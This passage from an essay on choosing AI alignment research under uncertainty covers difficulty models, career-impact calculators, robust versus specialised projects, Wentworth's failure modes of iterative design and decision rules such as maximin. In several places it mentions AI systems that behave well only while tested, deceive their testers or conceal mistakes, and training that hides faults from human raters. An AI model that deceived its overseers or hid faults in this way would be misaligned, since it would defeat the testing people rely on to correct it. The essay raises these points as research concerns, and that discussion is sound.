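Researchers have spent roughly 3,500 researcher-years on alignment without solving it, which narrows the range for D to between 3,500 and a million. This raises the marginal chance at 20,000 researcher-years from one in 138,000 to one in 113,000. But the failure so far also makes it slightly more likely that the problem has no solution. Someone who began 80 per cent sure that a solution existed should now be about 77 per cent sure, and multiplying by this figure lowers the marginal chance to about one in 148,000. The two corrections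 nearly cancel, and both matter little compared with the uncertainty about the deadline.

Both corrections depend on people recognising a solution when they have one. That is a safe assumption for a fusion reactor but not for alignment, because a system with the wrong goals may behave well for as long as people are testing it. Researchers might then stop working on a problem they hadn't solved. This risk, which the model leaves out, is a reason to value methods for checking whether alignment has worked.

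The flat shape can be wrong too. If the work includes a predictable part, such as 1,000 researcher-years of routine testing, D can't be smaller than that and may well be just above it. If a slow but certain method is known to take 100,000 researcher-years, much of the probability falls at that point. Someone who thinks alignment is probably either very easy or nearly hopeless has a distribution with two peaks, and the formula would give badly wrong results for that person.

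Alignment may also be a matter of degree. A coding agent that conceals its mistakes half as often is worth having, but in the model half a solution is worth nothing. The model therefore fits worlds where the takeover argument is sound better than worlds where it fails. Even where the argument fails, progress can be misleading, because nearly all of a problem's difficulty may lie in one part. Solving the other parts would then look like steady progress but bring the solution hardly any closer.

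AI systems may do much of the research themselves. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) points out that once an AI system can do a job, a funder can run as many equally skilled copies as it can pay for. If AI systems contributed the equivalent of 180,000 researcher-years before the deadline, the total would rise from 20,000 to 200,000, and an extra human researcher-year would be worth a tenth as much. People working now would then do better to concentrate on research the AI systems could not do later, or on making the AI systems' work trustworthy enough to use.

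### What one career adds

*The impact you might have working on AI safety* applies the problem of the deadline to individual careers with a calculator. Users enter their beliefs about when researchers will solve alignment and when somebody will build an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that would destroy humanity. An AGI is a system about as capable as people at most tasks. Users then estimate how much their employer contributes to the field and how much they would speed their employer up. The calculator works out how much they would raise the chance that alignment is solved first. Users are supposed to allow for the fact that someone slightly worse would usually take the job if they turned it down.

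One person has only a tiny effect on when alignment is solved. If a field does 2,000 researcher-years of work each year, one more researcher-year brings the solution forward by a two-thousandth of a year, or between four and five hours. The extra work saves the world only if the solution would otherwise have come too late by less than that.

The calculator's creator calls its assumptions "very strong, and wrong", and does not know which way they bias the result. The calculator assumes that the two dates are independent, although work on more capable AI might also help with alignment. It treats alignment as solved only when the solution is cheap enough for every developer to adopt, and it leaves out anything that happens after 2100.

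In 2022, a prospective safety researcher published another, simpler career model. The researcher assumed that, in the cases where safety work plausibly mattered, the whole research community had a 10 per cent chance of averting disaster, and divided this by the number of people in the field. With 1,000 people, each would have a one in 10,000 chance of making the difference.

A commenter objected that this was the average contribution, whereas someone deciding whether to join the field needs the marginal one. A field of 500 people would have much more than half the chance of success of a field of 1,000, so the second 500 must add less than the first. In the example above, Cotton-Barratt's model gives an average contribution per researcher-year of 0.43/20,000, or about one in 46,000, which is three times the marginal contribution of one in 138,000. In general, the average is ln(z/x) times the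 marginal contribution, so the error grows as the field does.

The correction can also be small. The commenter suggested assuming that each doubling of total effort reduces the risk by 5 to 10 per cent. In a field of 1,000 people, the next person would then have a chance of between about 1 in 14,000 and 1 in 7,000 of making the difference, which is close to the original 1 in 10,000. The model's author accepted the objection and added a correction based on what would happen if the field were half its size.

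An undergraduate took up the suggestion in a 2026 calculator, using 5 per cent per doubling, and estimated that a new graduate's research career is worth as much as donating about $5 million a year to highly effective health charities. As the undergraduate acknowledged, nobody has measured the 5 per cent. The calculator also used a 0.75 per cent risk of AI catastrophe and attributed it to a group of forecasters whose actual estimate was 25 per cent. Because the result is proportional to this risk, the error made it about 33 times smaller.

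Someone might give the takeover argument a 0.2 chance of being sound and assume that, if it is, everyone dies unless researchers solve alignment in time. If each extra researcher-year would then have a 1 in 138,000 chance of making the difference, it would save about 12,000 lives in expectation (0.2 × 8 billion / 138,000). That may be a good reason to work on alignment, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two alignment projects, because the same calculation gives nearly every project a large number. The choice depends on how the projects compare in each world.

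### When robust research beats specialised research

Give each world a weight, w, made of three factors:

w = probability of the world × what is at stake in it × how far marginal work can change the outcome

The model of unknown difficulty applies to the third factor, which we can call leverage. If there is a deadline, leverage is the marginal chance, 1/(z × ln(y/x)).

Take two worlds with weights w₁ and w₂. The best specialised project for one world achieves that world's full weight and nothing in the other, so a chooser who can do only one specialised project should pick the world with the larger weight. A robust project achieves some fraction a of a specialist's effectiveness in both worlds, which makes its total value a × (w₁ + w₂). It beats the best specialised project only if

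a > larger weight / (w₁ + w₂)

Suppose the takeover argument has a 0.2 chance of being sound, with 100 units at stake if it is and 5 if it isn't, and leverage is 1 in both worlds. The weights are then 0.2 × 100 = 20 and 0.8 × 5 = 4. A robust project has to be more than 20/24, or 83 per cent, as effective in each world as a project specialised for that world. This is a demanding standard for work with two purposes. If 20 units were at stake when the argument is unsound, instead of 5, the second weight would be 16 and the threshold would fall to 20/36, or 56 per cent.

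A real project is unlikely to be equally effective in both worlds. The mathematician choosing between the theory of idealised agents and methods for detecting cheating might judge that the detector would be half as effective as the best specialised work if the takeover argument is sound, and 90 per cent as effective if it isn't. With weights of 20 and 4, the detector is worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.9 × 4 = 13.6, which is less than the 20 for the specialised work. With weights of 20 and 16, the detector is worth more, at 24.4.

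The right comparison, though, is with the best specialised work this particular person could do. If the mathematician would achieve only 60 per cent of what the best specialist could, the theory is worth 12, and the detector is the better choice even with weights of 20 and 4.

Specialised work may also do some good in the other world, which raises the threshold. If the worlds have weights of 20 and 16, and the best specialised project for the first is a quarter as effective as a specialist in the second, that project would be worth 20 plus a quarter of 16, or 24. A robust project would then need to be 67 per cent as effective as a specialist instead of 56 per cent. More worlds lower the threshold if their weights are similar. With six equal weights, it would be 17 per cent if specialised work helped in only one world, but few projects would be useful in all six.

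These weights also apply only to the next unit of work. As more people work on the leading specialised topic, its leverage falls and robust projects become relatively more attractive.

### Why high stakes count against robust work

By the test, high stakes favour robust research only if they are high in several worlds, though people often recommend it because so much is at stake. Suppose someone decides that a takeover would be ten times as bad as they had thought, because it would also prevent all future generations from existing. If the other world's stakes stay the same, weights of 20 and 16 become 200 and 16, and the threshold rises from 56 to 93 per cent. This person now has more reason to work on AI risk but less reason to choose work that helps either way.

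The stakes might be just as high in both worlds, for example if Kulveit and colleagues are right about gradual disempowerment. But a world's weight also depends on how much leverage research has there, and they know of no concrete plan for preventing that outcome. Multiplying the stakes in the second world by four and dividing the leverage of ordinary alignment research there by four leaves that world's weight unchanged.

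The economic model in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) shows that the answer can depend strongly on how much of the risk spending can remove. The paper calculates what share of national income people should spend on reducing the risk that AI kills everyone, counting only people alive today. In its main case, the risk is 1 per cent over a decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's income would remove a quarter of it. The best level of spending is then 15.8 per cent of GDP each year. If spending could remove only a tenth of the risk, the best level would be zero, even though the risk would still be 1 per cent.

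Jones then drew his inputs at random ten million times. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the draws, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. His model covers every way of reducing the risk, including research, and his results suggest that the average can be large even if the money would achieve almost nothing in many cases.

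How much is at stake in a world also depends on how good the future would be if people avoided a takeover. Forethought's researchers considered this for cases where AI systems automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Two of them made separate estimates on a scale where 1 is close to the best possible future. One gave 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, while the other gave 0.044 and 0.068. The first researcher's estimates were four to five times higher, but both agreed that preventing a takeover would be worth somewhat more in the 2035 case, by 29 per cent and 54 per cent respectively.

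On these figures, reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case is worth as much as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case, leaving aside how likely each date is. Forethought warns that its researchers might have ranked the dates differently on another day. A difference of this size is small compared with the disagreement over probabilities.

That disagreement has a large effect on the break-even test. Keep 100 units at stake if the takeover argument is sound and 5 if it isn't, with equal leverage, and change only the probability that it is sound:

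| Chance that the takeover argument is sound | Weight if sound | Weight if unsound | Effectiveness a robust project needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 4.95 | 83% |
| 5% | 5 | 4.75 | 51% |
| 20% | 20 | 4 | 83% |
| 50% | 50 | 2.5 | 95% |
| 90% | 90 | 0.5 | 99% |

Robust research is most likely to be the best choice for someone who thinks the takeover argument has about a 5 per cent chance of holding, because the low probability of a takeover then roughly offsets the greater harm it would do. With these stakes, someone at 50 per cent, though the most unsure, should nearly always specialise in research that assumes the argument holds. At 1 per cent, the best specialised work is on the ordinary harms of AI, and robust research again has to be 83 per cent as effective as that work to be worth choosing.

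## Should researchers bet on the worlds where their work matters most?

A researcher may have good reason to work on a world they consider unlikely, because the choice depends on stakes and leverage as well as probability. Suppose the researcher gives one world a 95 per cent chance and another 5 per cent, with equal stakes in both. If a year of work is more than 19 times as likely to change the outcome in the second world, they should spend the year on that world, even though the work will probably turn out to be useless.

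Medics do something similar when there are too many casualties. They treat the people whose survival depends on treatment, and pass over those who will recover without help and those nobody can save. But medics can examine their patients, whereas alignment researchers disagree about which worlds their work could change. And acting as if an assumption were true gives researchers no reason to believe it.

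### Worlds where trial and error fails

Engineers improve most technology by building something, seeing what goes wrong, fixing it and trying again. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) argues that if this process works for AI, people will find and correct the dangerous faults, and humanity will probably survive. The worlds where AI kills everyone are therefore mostly worlds where the process fails, and Wentworth concludes that anyone who wants to reduce the risk of extinction should concentrate on those.

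The loop can fail in two well-known ways. AI capabilities might jump so suddenly that the first dangerous system has to be right the first time, or a system might behave well to deceive the people testing it. Wentworth thinks some less dramatic failures are more robust. One is that people train problems out of sight. He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers soon write programs that fail silently, so the executive stops hearing about problems even though customers have as many as before.

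Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same effect. Raters mark down the faults they notice, so training removes those and favours the faults that people systematically miss. This can happen with weak models too, because it requires no intent to deceive. He calls the method "uniquely terrible" among alignment schemes because it makes problems less visible.

People may also not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, somebody asks a language model to design a cheap fusion generator that fits in a garage. The design works and people all over the world copy it, but nobody thought to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. An AI adviser might raise the question unprompted, but then people would have to judge the adviser. Wentworth compares them to a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder from a dung heap, coal and brimstone. If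 one adviser warned of an explosion and another said the ceremony was for seeing distant places, the lord could not easily tell which was right. Some harms also take too long to appear. A laboratory test of leaded petrol would have had to run for decades, at large scale, to show how the lead harmed people.

The reason he considers most fundamental comes from an earlier essay by Christiano. Trial and error can find the best way to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because it is easy to check whether he does, but it can't help Bob work out whether he should. Engineers in most fields have a fairly good idea of what they want, but in alignment, finding out what people want is a central part of the problem.

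These are good reasons to expect faults to go unnoticed, but many hidden faults are not fatal. People did eventually trace the damage from leaded petrol and ban it, so in that case the loop was only very slow. Wentworth considers the objection that large organisations hide problems all the time and we haven't died of it, and answers that it is hard to wipe out humanity with 20th-century capabilities. This answer relies on the takeover argument's premises about capability and human resistance, so his advice is most convincing to people who already find those premises likely.

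His argument doesn't rule out experimental work either. A detector of cheating exposes hidden faults, so it could repair the loop in a world where the loop would otherwise fail. On this reasoning, the mathematician choosing between two offers should ask whether the detector would find faults that ordinary testing misses. But if developers then trained their models until the detector stopped raising alarms, they would repeat the executive's mistake.

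### The dispute over the middle

A commenter on the post objected that Wentworth had assumed the loop either works or fails. The commenter thought that trial and error could work to varying degrees, and that humanity would survive if it worked well enough. Research on human feedback fixes some problems and hides others, but on balance it might take the world from just below the level needed for survival to just above it.

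Wentworth replied that such research would make no difference even in worlds where the loop works, because companies run the loop without help from alignment researchers. Customers complain, engineers file bug reports, and companies hire testers and train away whatever problems they find, he argued. The critic answered that this describes only the easiest worlds. In harder ones, human feedback might work only because researchers had studied it thoroughly in advance. Or it might not work, but finding its failures early would have helped researchers develop something better.

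Wentworth then accepted that he was making a substantive claim about probabilities. He considered the middle worlds rare enough to ignore. He thought it would take "a really weird accident" for ordinary business to provide too few cycles of trial and error, but for a few more from researchers to be enough.

The critic then pointed out that Wentworth had also put the probability of the loop failing close to 1. If that is right, nearly all worlds are hard, so they don't form an easy cluster and a hard cluster with a gap between them. Wentworth agreed that this was his actual view. He had argued from the gap because that argument needed fewer assumptions.

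The critic added that if the loop might work, it is probably most useful to aim for the worlds where humanity narrowly succeeds or narrowly fails, perhaps even if those make up 5 per cent of worlds rather than 50. Wentworth remained suspicious of any argument that ends by recommending slightly more of what everyone already does. Even if he were convinced that the loop could work, he would expect most of the remaining danger to come from unusual problems that it handles badly, and would look for a better tool for those.

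The critic's 5 per cent and Wentworth's negligible sliver have very different consequences in the model of unknown difficulty. In the earlier example, people will have spent 20,000 researcher-years by the deadline, so the middle could run from 10,000 to 100,000 researcher-years. Someone who spreads their belief evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from 1,000 to a million puts a third of it in this range, and one more researcher-year then has about a 1 in 138,000 chance of deciding the outcome. The chance falls to 1 in 921,000 if the range holds 5 per cent of belief, and to 1 in 4.6 million if it holds 1 per cent. At 1 per cent, the extra year is worth about 33 times less than under the even spread.

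In this model, one extra year decides the outcome only by accident, whatever the project, so the remark about a weird accident doesn't show that the middle is as small as 1 per cent. The relevant comparison is between the probability of that accident and the chance that some other kind of work would make the difference.

Suppose the alternative is the theory of idealised agents, which could save us in worlds where trial and error fails. To use invented numbers, suppose theory has a 10 per cent chance of being able to solve the problem at all. If it can, it will need between 100 and a million researcher-years, and it will have received 1,000 by the deadline. Where trial and error has failed, an extra researcher-year of theory then has about a 1 in 92,000 chance of determining whether the problem is solved in time. Multiplying this by the chance that trial and error fails gives the last column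 of the table.

| How many researcher-years of trial and error would be enough | How often an extra year of trial and error decides the outcome | How often an extra year of theory does |
|---|---|---|
| A third of belief below 10,000, a third in the middle, a third above 100,000 | 1 in 138,000 | 1 in 163,000 |
| 1% below, 1% in the middle, 98% above | 1 in 4.6 million | 1 in 93,000 |
| 98% below, 1% in the middle, 1% above | 1 in 4.6 million | 1 in 5.4 million |

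Theory is about 50 times better in the second row but slightly worse in the third, although the middle is equally thin in both. In the third row, trial and error nearly always succeeds, so theory can add little. A thin middle is therefore not enough to support Wentworth's choice. He also needs to be right that trial and error will almost certainly fail, so the critic was right to ask which of the two positions he was defending.

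Near-certainty of this kind is hard to justify when informed people disagree so much. The critic found it odd that Wentworth quoted Christiano in support, since Christiano considers the effect he described much less important than Wentworth does. A discussion of *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* includes a useful distinction between a person's impression of the evidence and the view they should hold after considering other people's opinions. Somebody's impression might be that alignment is more than 99 per cent likely to happen by default, but their considered view should be much less certain. The same applies to people who are nearly certain of failure.

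A researcher might be 80 per cent confident in the second row of the table and give the remaining 20 per cent to the first. On average, the middle would hold about 7.5 per cent of belief, and an extra year of trial and error would have a 1 in 617,000 chance of deciding the outcome. That is more than seven times the chance in the second row alone, and nearly all of the increase comes from the first row, which this researcher thinks is probably wrong. An extra year of theory would have about a 1 in 102,000 chance of deciding the outcome, so theory is still better, but by a factor of 6 rather than 50. If theory had a 1 per cent chance of being able to solve the problem instead of 10 per cent, trial and error would be the better choice.

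One defender of experiments on existing AI systems sees no harm in some people working on mathematics and philosophy, but thinks the same asymmetry makes it a mistake to discourage such experiments. Discouraging them would give up a substantial chance of success in worlds where trial and error could work, for a very small gain in worlds where it never could.

### Worlds where effort would be enough

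An unsigned essay, *Different Senses of Alignment by Default*, recommends betting on the worlds that Wentworth dismisses as too rare to matter. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected it under a rule against AI-assisted writing, so it has no authority of its own, but it clearly sorts opinions about alignment difficulty into five positions.

| Position | Central claim | What special effort would add |
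|---|---|---|
| Strong alignment by default | Advanced intelligence brings good behaviour with it | Nothing |
| Semi-weak alignment by default | Companies' commercial interest in safe products is enough | Some help, but not necessary |
| Weak alignment by default | Commercial interest is enough when combined with normal concern among employees, existing norms and the usual policy responses | Some help, but not necessary |
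| Tractable alignment | The defaults fail, but targeted research, feasible new policies and unusual care inside the laboratories can succeed | The difference between success and failure |
| Intractable alignment | Catastrophe is likely unless governments drastically restrict AI development | Little, unless it goes into restricting development |

The essay gives the tractable position a probability a little below 50 per cent. It gives weak alignment by default a substantial probability, and the semi-weak and intractable positions low but not negligible ones. It considers the tractable worlds the most "affectable", meaning that human choices have the greatest effect on what happens in them. In the other worlds, extra work is unnecessary or hopeless, or has to aim at restricting AI development, which would require international agreement. Researchers can therefore give the tractable worlds the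 most weight even if they think those worlds are fairly unlikely.

This advice is closer to Wentworth's than it looks. Both authors want people to work where effort changes the result, but they disagree about whether more effort of the usual kind would help. Wentworth doesn't recommend working on hopeless worlds. A world where trial and error fails but another line of research succeeds would count as tractable in the essay's sense, because special effort saves it.

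The idea of an affectable world is also circular. The essay defines tractable worlds as those where special effort is needed and likely to succeed, so special effort is valuable there by definition. A researcher still has to work out which features of the actual world would make it tractable, and for which projects. The whole field's effort may also be decisive when one more person's isn't, and the same difference between average and marginal contributions affects calculations about careers.

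Researchers can replace some of this betting with evidence about the actual world. According to *alignment is proven tractable* (2026), much of the discussion before about 2022 assumed that nobody could convey human intentions or values to a computer at all. Language models have changed that, and the post calls for reconsidering the older arguments about difficulty, while warning that a tractable problem isn't necessarily a solved one. Models can work out what people mean, which removes one reason to expect alignment to be nearly impossible and should shift some belief towards moderate difficulty. But the takeover argument's premise about goals concerns what a system pursues, not what it understands.

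### Betting on an early deadline

Many people make the same kind of argument about when dangerous AI will arrive. They accept that it may arrive late, but say researchers should work as if it will arrive soon, because each contribution would count for more in that case.

In the earlier example, an extra researcher-year had 3.3 times as much leverage with a deadline at the end of 2028 as with one in 2035. If these were the only two possibilities and the stakes were the same in both, someone who gave 2028 more than a 23 per cent chance should bet on it. Forethought's researchers give two estimates in which preventing a takeover is worth somewhat more in the later case, and these raise the threshold to 28 and 32 per cent.

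Work by AI systems could remove most of the early case's advantage. Suppose that, whichever date is right, AI systems contribute 180,000 researcher-years shortly before the deadline. The totals become about 186,000 for the early date and 200,000 for the later one, so an extra human year has 7 per cent more leverage in the early case. With Forethought's figures, a researcher would then need to give the early date a 55 to 59 per cent chance before betting on it.

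Betting on a deadline that is too late is also a worse mistake than betting on one that is too early. A two-year project can still be useful if the deadline turns out to be 2035, unless later AI systems have made it obsolete. If the deadline turns out to be 2028, a ten-year project will be unfinished, and useful only if it has already produced usable results. Someone who is unsure of the date can therefore favour short projects without believing that the deadline is early.

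### When a bet becomes wishful thinking

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published a post announcing a new MIRI strategy called "Death With Dignity". Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), says Yudkowsky was mostly serious despite the date, and notes that he had used the phrase repeatedly in conversations the year before. Yudkowsky thought humanity was very likely doomed and that nobody had a plan that could plausibly work. He worried that people would lose motivation, since even doubling such a small chance of survival "will only take them from 0% to 0%". He suggested that they aim instead to help humanity die with slightly more dignity, which he measured by the log odds of survival.

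If p is the chance of survival, the odds are p/(1 − p), and each doubling of the odds adds the same amount to their logarithm. Going from a 0.001 per cent chance to 0.002 per cent therefore adds as much dignity, measured in log odds, as going from one in three to one in two. Measuring progress this way may help people stay motivated, and for someone with a single overall estimate of p, ranking plans by log odds gives the same order as ranking them by probability.

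Log odds become misleading when someone averages them across worlds. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, one with a 0.001 per cent chance of survival and the other with a one in three chance. One project doubles the odds in the bleak world. Another raises the chance in the hopeful world from 33 to 49 per cent, which slightly less than doubles the odds. The first project produces the larger gain in average log odds, but it raises the overall chance of survival by only 0.0005 percentage points, while the second raises it by almost 8. A researcher choosing which world to focus on should average the probabilities instead, as expected value requires.

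Yudkowsky also warned against what he called comfortable improbabilities, unlikely assumptions that people adopt because their plans would work if the assumptions were true. A commenter on Ladish's post said that people who can't face the likely outcome start thinking only about worlds where their plans might succeed, and that after doing this a couple of times they are living in a fantasy. The commenter recalled Yudkowsky saying that a person can do this about once before it becomes a bad idea.

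Multiplying the probabilities shows why the limit is so low. Suppose a project will help only if progress is gradual, the leading company cooperates and governments delay the most dangerous systems. If each of these has a 30 per cent chance and they are independent, all three will hold with probability

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

or 2.7 per cent. Someone who judges the project only by what it would achieve if all three held overestimates its value 37 times. It would have to be 37 times as effective as a project that needs none of them just to be equally good. The assumptions may also support one another. If gradual progress made each of the other two 60 per cent likely, and they were otherwise independent, the chance of all three would be 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 11 per cent, and the project would have to be only about nine times as effective.

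It is reasonable to work on a project that pays off only under unlikely conditions, provided its value is still high enough after being multiplied by the probability of those conditions. The researcher in the opening example who works on a 5 per cent world has made one such assumption and fully discounted the project's value for it. Researchers go wrong when they make an assumption, stop discounting for it, and then make another.

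Ladish agreed with Yudkowsky about the danger but found the talk of dying demotivating. He proposed the phrase "play to your outs", from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind often can't win by limiting losses. It is better to work out which cards could still turn the game around, called "outs", and play in a way that wins if one of them comes up. For AI, Ladish thought this might mean spending most of one's time looking for outs, for example by searching for new alignment strategies or exceptionally talented researchers.

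He distinguished comfortable improbabilities from "things that have to work in order to avoid extinction". He expected any successful plan to need several things to go right, and thought a person could legitimately work on one of them even if the others probably wouldn't happen in time.

If every route to survival requires governments to delay the most dangerous systems, and there is a 30 per cent chance that they will, then every project aimed at survival loses 70 per cent of its value and their ranking stays the same. A convenient assumption can change the ranking because it reduces the value of only the project that relies on it. For example, suppose one project needs only the delay, while another also needs gradual progress and a cooperative company, each with an independent 30 per cent chance. If the second project would be five times as effective when all three conditions hold, it is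 worth 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 5 = 0.135, against 0.3 for the first.

The shared condition cancels out only if all the projects being compared depend on it for all their value. A cheating detector that also prevents ordinary harms would still prevent them if governments didn't act. People comparing it with a specialised project should therefore consider how likely each condition is to be met, including the conditions that every route to survival requires.

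It is also hard to know what every route requires. Commenters on Ladish's post objected that a card player can work out the outs by knowing what is in the deck, but nobody has such a list for AI. Somebody who thinks of one way to survive may treat its requirements as necessary because nobody has thought of the other ways yet. Ladish replied that he didn't know of any outs himself, but was working on things that outs might require and hoping that somebody would find good ones.

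Those unknown outs matter most when a plan would do serious harm. A commenter pointed out that someone who sees buying time as humanity's only hope may find a very harmful way of buying it reasonable, without noticing that they are assuming nobody else will ever find a better way. Another noted that a losing card player should take even the smallest chance, because any win is better than any loss. But in life the size of the chance matters, because a drastic step may be worth a great deal of pain if it improves the odds of survival by 2 per cent, and may not be if it improves them by 0.02 per cent.

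Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, disputed Yudkowsky's starting point in a 2023 post called "Success without dignity". He thought humanity had a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field devoted to the problem hardly grew and made no surprising discoveries. He still saw reason for more effort, because he thought that events could go many different ways and that extra effort is most valuable in such a situation. His reasoning resembles the case for affectable worlds, but he considers those worlds reasonably likely, so someone who agrees with him can work on them without assuming anything improbable.

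People who bet separately can also undermine each other's work. A commenter on Ladish's post imagined a hundred people playing to their outs without shared leadership, and expected much of their work to conflict. For example, one group might campaign to halt AI development while another joined the most careful company to help it get ahead. Each plan might make sense under its own assumptions, but each would make the other harder to carry out.

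A plan can therefore do harm in the worlds where its assumptions fail, and a bet that looks only at the favourable world leaves this out. Suppose a campaign would do 100 units of good if the three assumptions above held, and 3 units of harm otherwise. Its expected value is

0.027 × 100 − 0.973 × 3 = −0.2

so it does slightly more harm than good, even though the good it might do is more than 30 times as large as the harm. *Different Senses of Alignment by Default* raises a concern of this kind about policies designed for intractable worlds, which might be counterproductive if alignment is in fact tractable. Another version of the essay, *Senses of Alignment By Default*, therefore asks for policies that would help if alignment is tractable and do no harm if it turns out to be easier.

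One commenter understood Yudkowsky to want something similar, which was for people to keep doing safety work that does no damage if its assumptions are false, so that enough of it would be ready if an unexpected opportunity to use it arose. Another commenter compared useful alignment work to tidying up a program when nobody knows where the bugs are.

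## How can one choose without probabilities that everyone accepts?

Anyone who bets on an unlikely world needs some idea of how unlikely it is. Estimates of the danger from AI run from well under 1 per cent to more than 90 per cent, and some critics think that none of these numbers should influence public decisions. Decision theorists have rules for choosing without probabilities. Whether these rules favour research that helps whether or not the takeover argument holds depends mostly on how much is at stake in each world, though people often expect them to favour it.

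### Numbers without a method

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of human extinction from AI lack two kinds of support that a probability can have. One is a reference class, such as the similar drivers whose past accidents an insurer uses to estimate a driver's risk. The other is a reliable model of what is going on. In one story, Sherlock Holmes can give the exact odds of catching a thief because he has worked out that the thief is searching six plaster busts for a jewel. People have proposed animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as reference classes for AI risk, but neither is evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

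That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, and judgements differ widely. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and forecasting specialists with strong records spent months trying to persuade each other, but few people changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the specialists' was 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts gave at least 12 per cent, while a quarter of the specialists gave 0.12 per cent or less.

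Forecasters can usually earn trust by being right about other things, but a good record is little evidence that they can judge very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows an event's true probability, and another who gives the same forecasts except that they never go below 1 per cent, even for a one-in-a-million risk. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a standard scoring method needs about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the second forecaster is worse. A habit of exaggerating small risks could therefore go unnoticed, though the example doesn't show that anyone has the habit. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that many forecasters do, because worried people are more likely to enter the field. They don't discuss why forecasters might underestimate the risk.

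They are writing about public policy. They hold that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, but they accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. A researcher choosing a project restricts nobody's freedom, so the objection about legitimacy doesn't apply, although the estimates are just as unreliable.

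### Every choice implies some odds

People who refuse to name a probability still act as if they had one. A grant to prevent nuclear war may be worth making if the risk is 1 per cent and a waste of money if it is one in a quadrillion, and the funder must still accept or reject it.

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) turns this point against Narayanan and Kapoor, who say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction and that some policies suit a range of risk estimates. Hickman asks how large the increase would be and what range they mean. She works for Metaculus, a forecasting site, and offers its record on the war in Ukraine as evidence that numerical forecasts help. Its users put the chance of a Russian invasion at 34 per cent in mid-December 2021, 45 per cent in late January and 70 per cent on 11 February, 13 days before it happened,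 while news articles contradicted one another. But those forecasters could compare the build-up with earlier wars and learned the outcome within three months, and people forecasting extinction can do neither.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, points out that a probability doesn't have to convey how much anyone knows. A fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, and so does a coin that may be biased in an unknown direction. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him that one-off events can have probabilities, but they object that these particular estimates are unreliable. The disagreement is therefore about how much should depend on an unreliable estimate.

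Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends giving two numbers, with the gap between them showing how much we don't know. He imagines a die with only three of its six sides visible, one with a star and two blank. One side definitely has a star, so the evidence supports a "Belief" of 1/6 that a star will come up. Up to four sides could have one, so the "Plausibility" is 4/6. The gap closes as we see more sides. Such a range can be enough to choose a project if the same project is best at every value in it.

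### Dominance, maximin and minimax regret

Suppose a researcher can choose from three projects. The invented scores below measure how much good each project would do compared with doing nothing.

| Project | Takeover argument sound | Takeover argument unsound | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover specialist | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Present-harm specialist | 1 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
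| Robust project | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The least controversial rule is dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every world and better in at least one. A badly designed robust project that scored 5 and 3 would score lower than the robust project in the table in both worlds, so one can reject it without using probabilities. But none of the three projects in the table dominates another. Dominance can remove poor options, though it rarely leaves just one.

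The maximin rule, which decision theorists associate with the statistician Abraham Wald, is to choose the option whose worst result is best. At worst, the takeover specialist achieves nothing, the present-harm specialist achieves 1, and the robust project achieves 4. Someone who uses maximin therefore chooses the robust project.

Another statistician, Leonard Savage, proposed minimax regret in 1951. Regret is the gap between what an option achieves in a world and what the best available option would have achieved there. Under Savage's rule, one chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. If the takeover argument is sound, the best score is 10 and the robust project scores 6, so its regret is 4. If the argument is unsound, the best score is 6 and the robust project scores 4, so its regret is 2. Its largest regret is therefore 4, compared with 6 for the takeover specialist and 9 for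 the present-harm specialist, so one would choose the robust project.

Expected value gives the same answer for some probabilities. If p is the chance that the takeover argument is sound, the expected scores are:

Takeover specialist: 10p
Present-harm specialist: p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 5p
Robust project: 6p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 2p

The robust project is the best choice when p is between 0.29 and 0.5. People who agree that p is in that range can agree on the project even if they disagree about the exact value of p.

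They may agree only on a wider range, such as 0.05 to 0.6. The expected score is then between 0.5 and 6 for the takeover specialist, between 3 and 5.75 for the present-harm specialist, and between 4.1 and 5.2 for the robust project. No project is best across the whole range, but the robust project has the highest minimum, so a cautious person could choose it.

### When the stakes are a hundred times higher

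Many people who worry about takeover think far more is at stake if the argument is sound. Multiplying the scores in that column by 100 changes the result under both rules.

| Project | Takeover argument sound | Takeover argument unsound | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover specialist | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Present-harm specialist | 100 | 6 | 6 | 900 |
| Robust project | 600 | 4 | 4 | 400 |

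Minimax regret now favours the takeover specialist, because any other choice might give up hundreds of units of good. Maximin favours the present-harm specialist. Every project now does the least good if the argument is unsound, so maximin depends only on that column, where the present-harm specialist does best. Neither rule favours the robust project.

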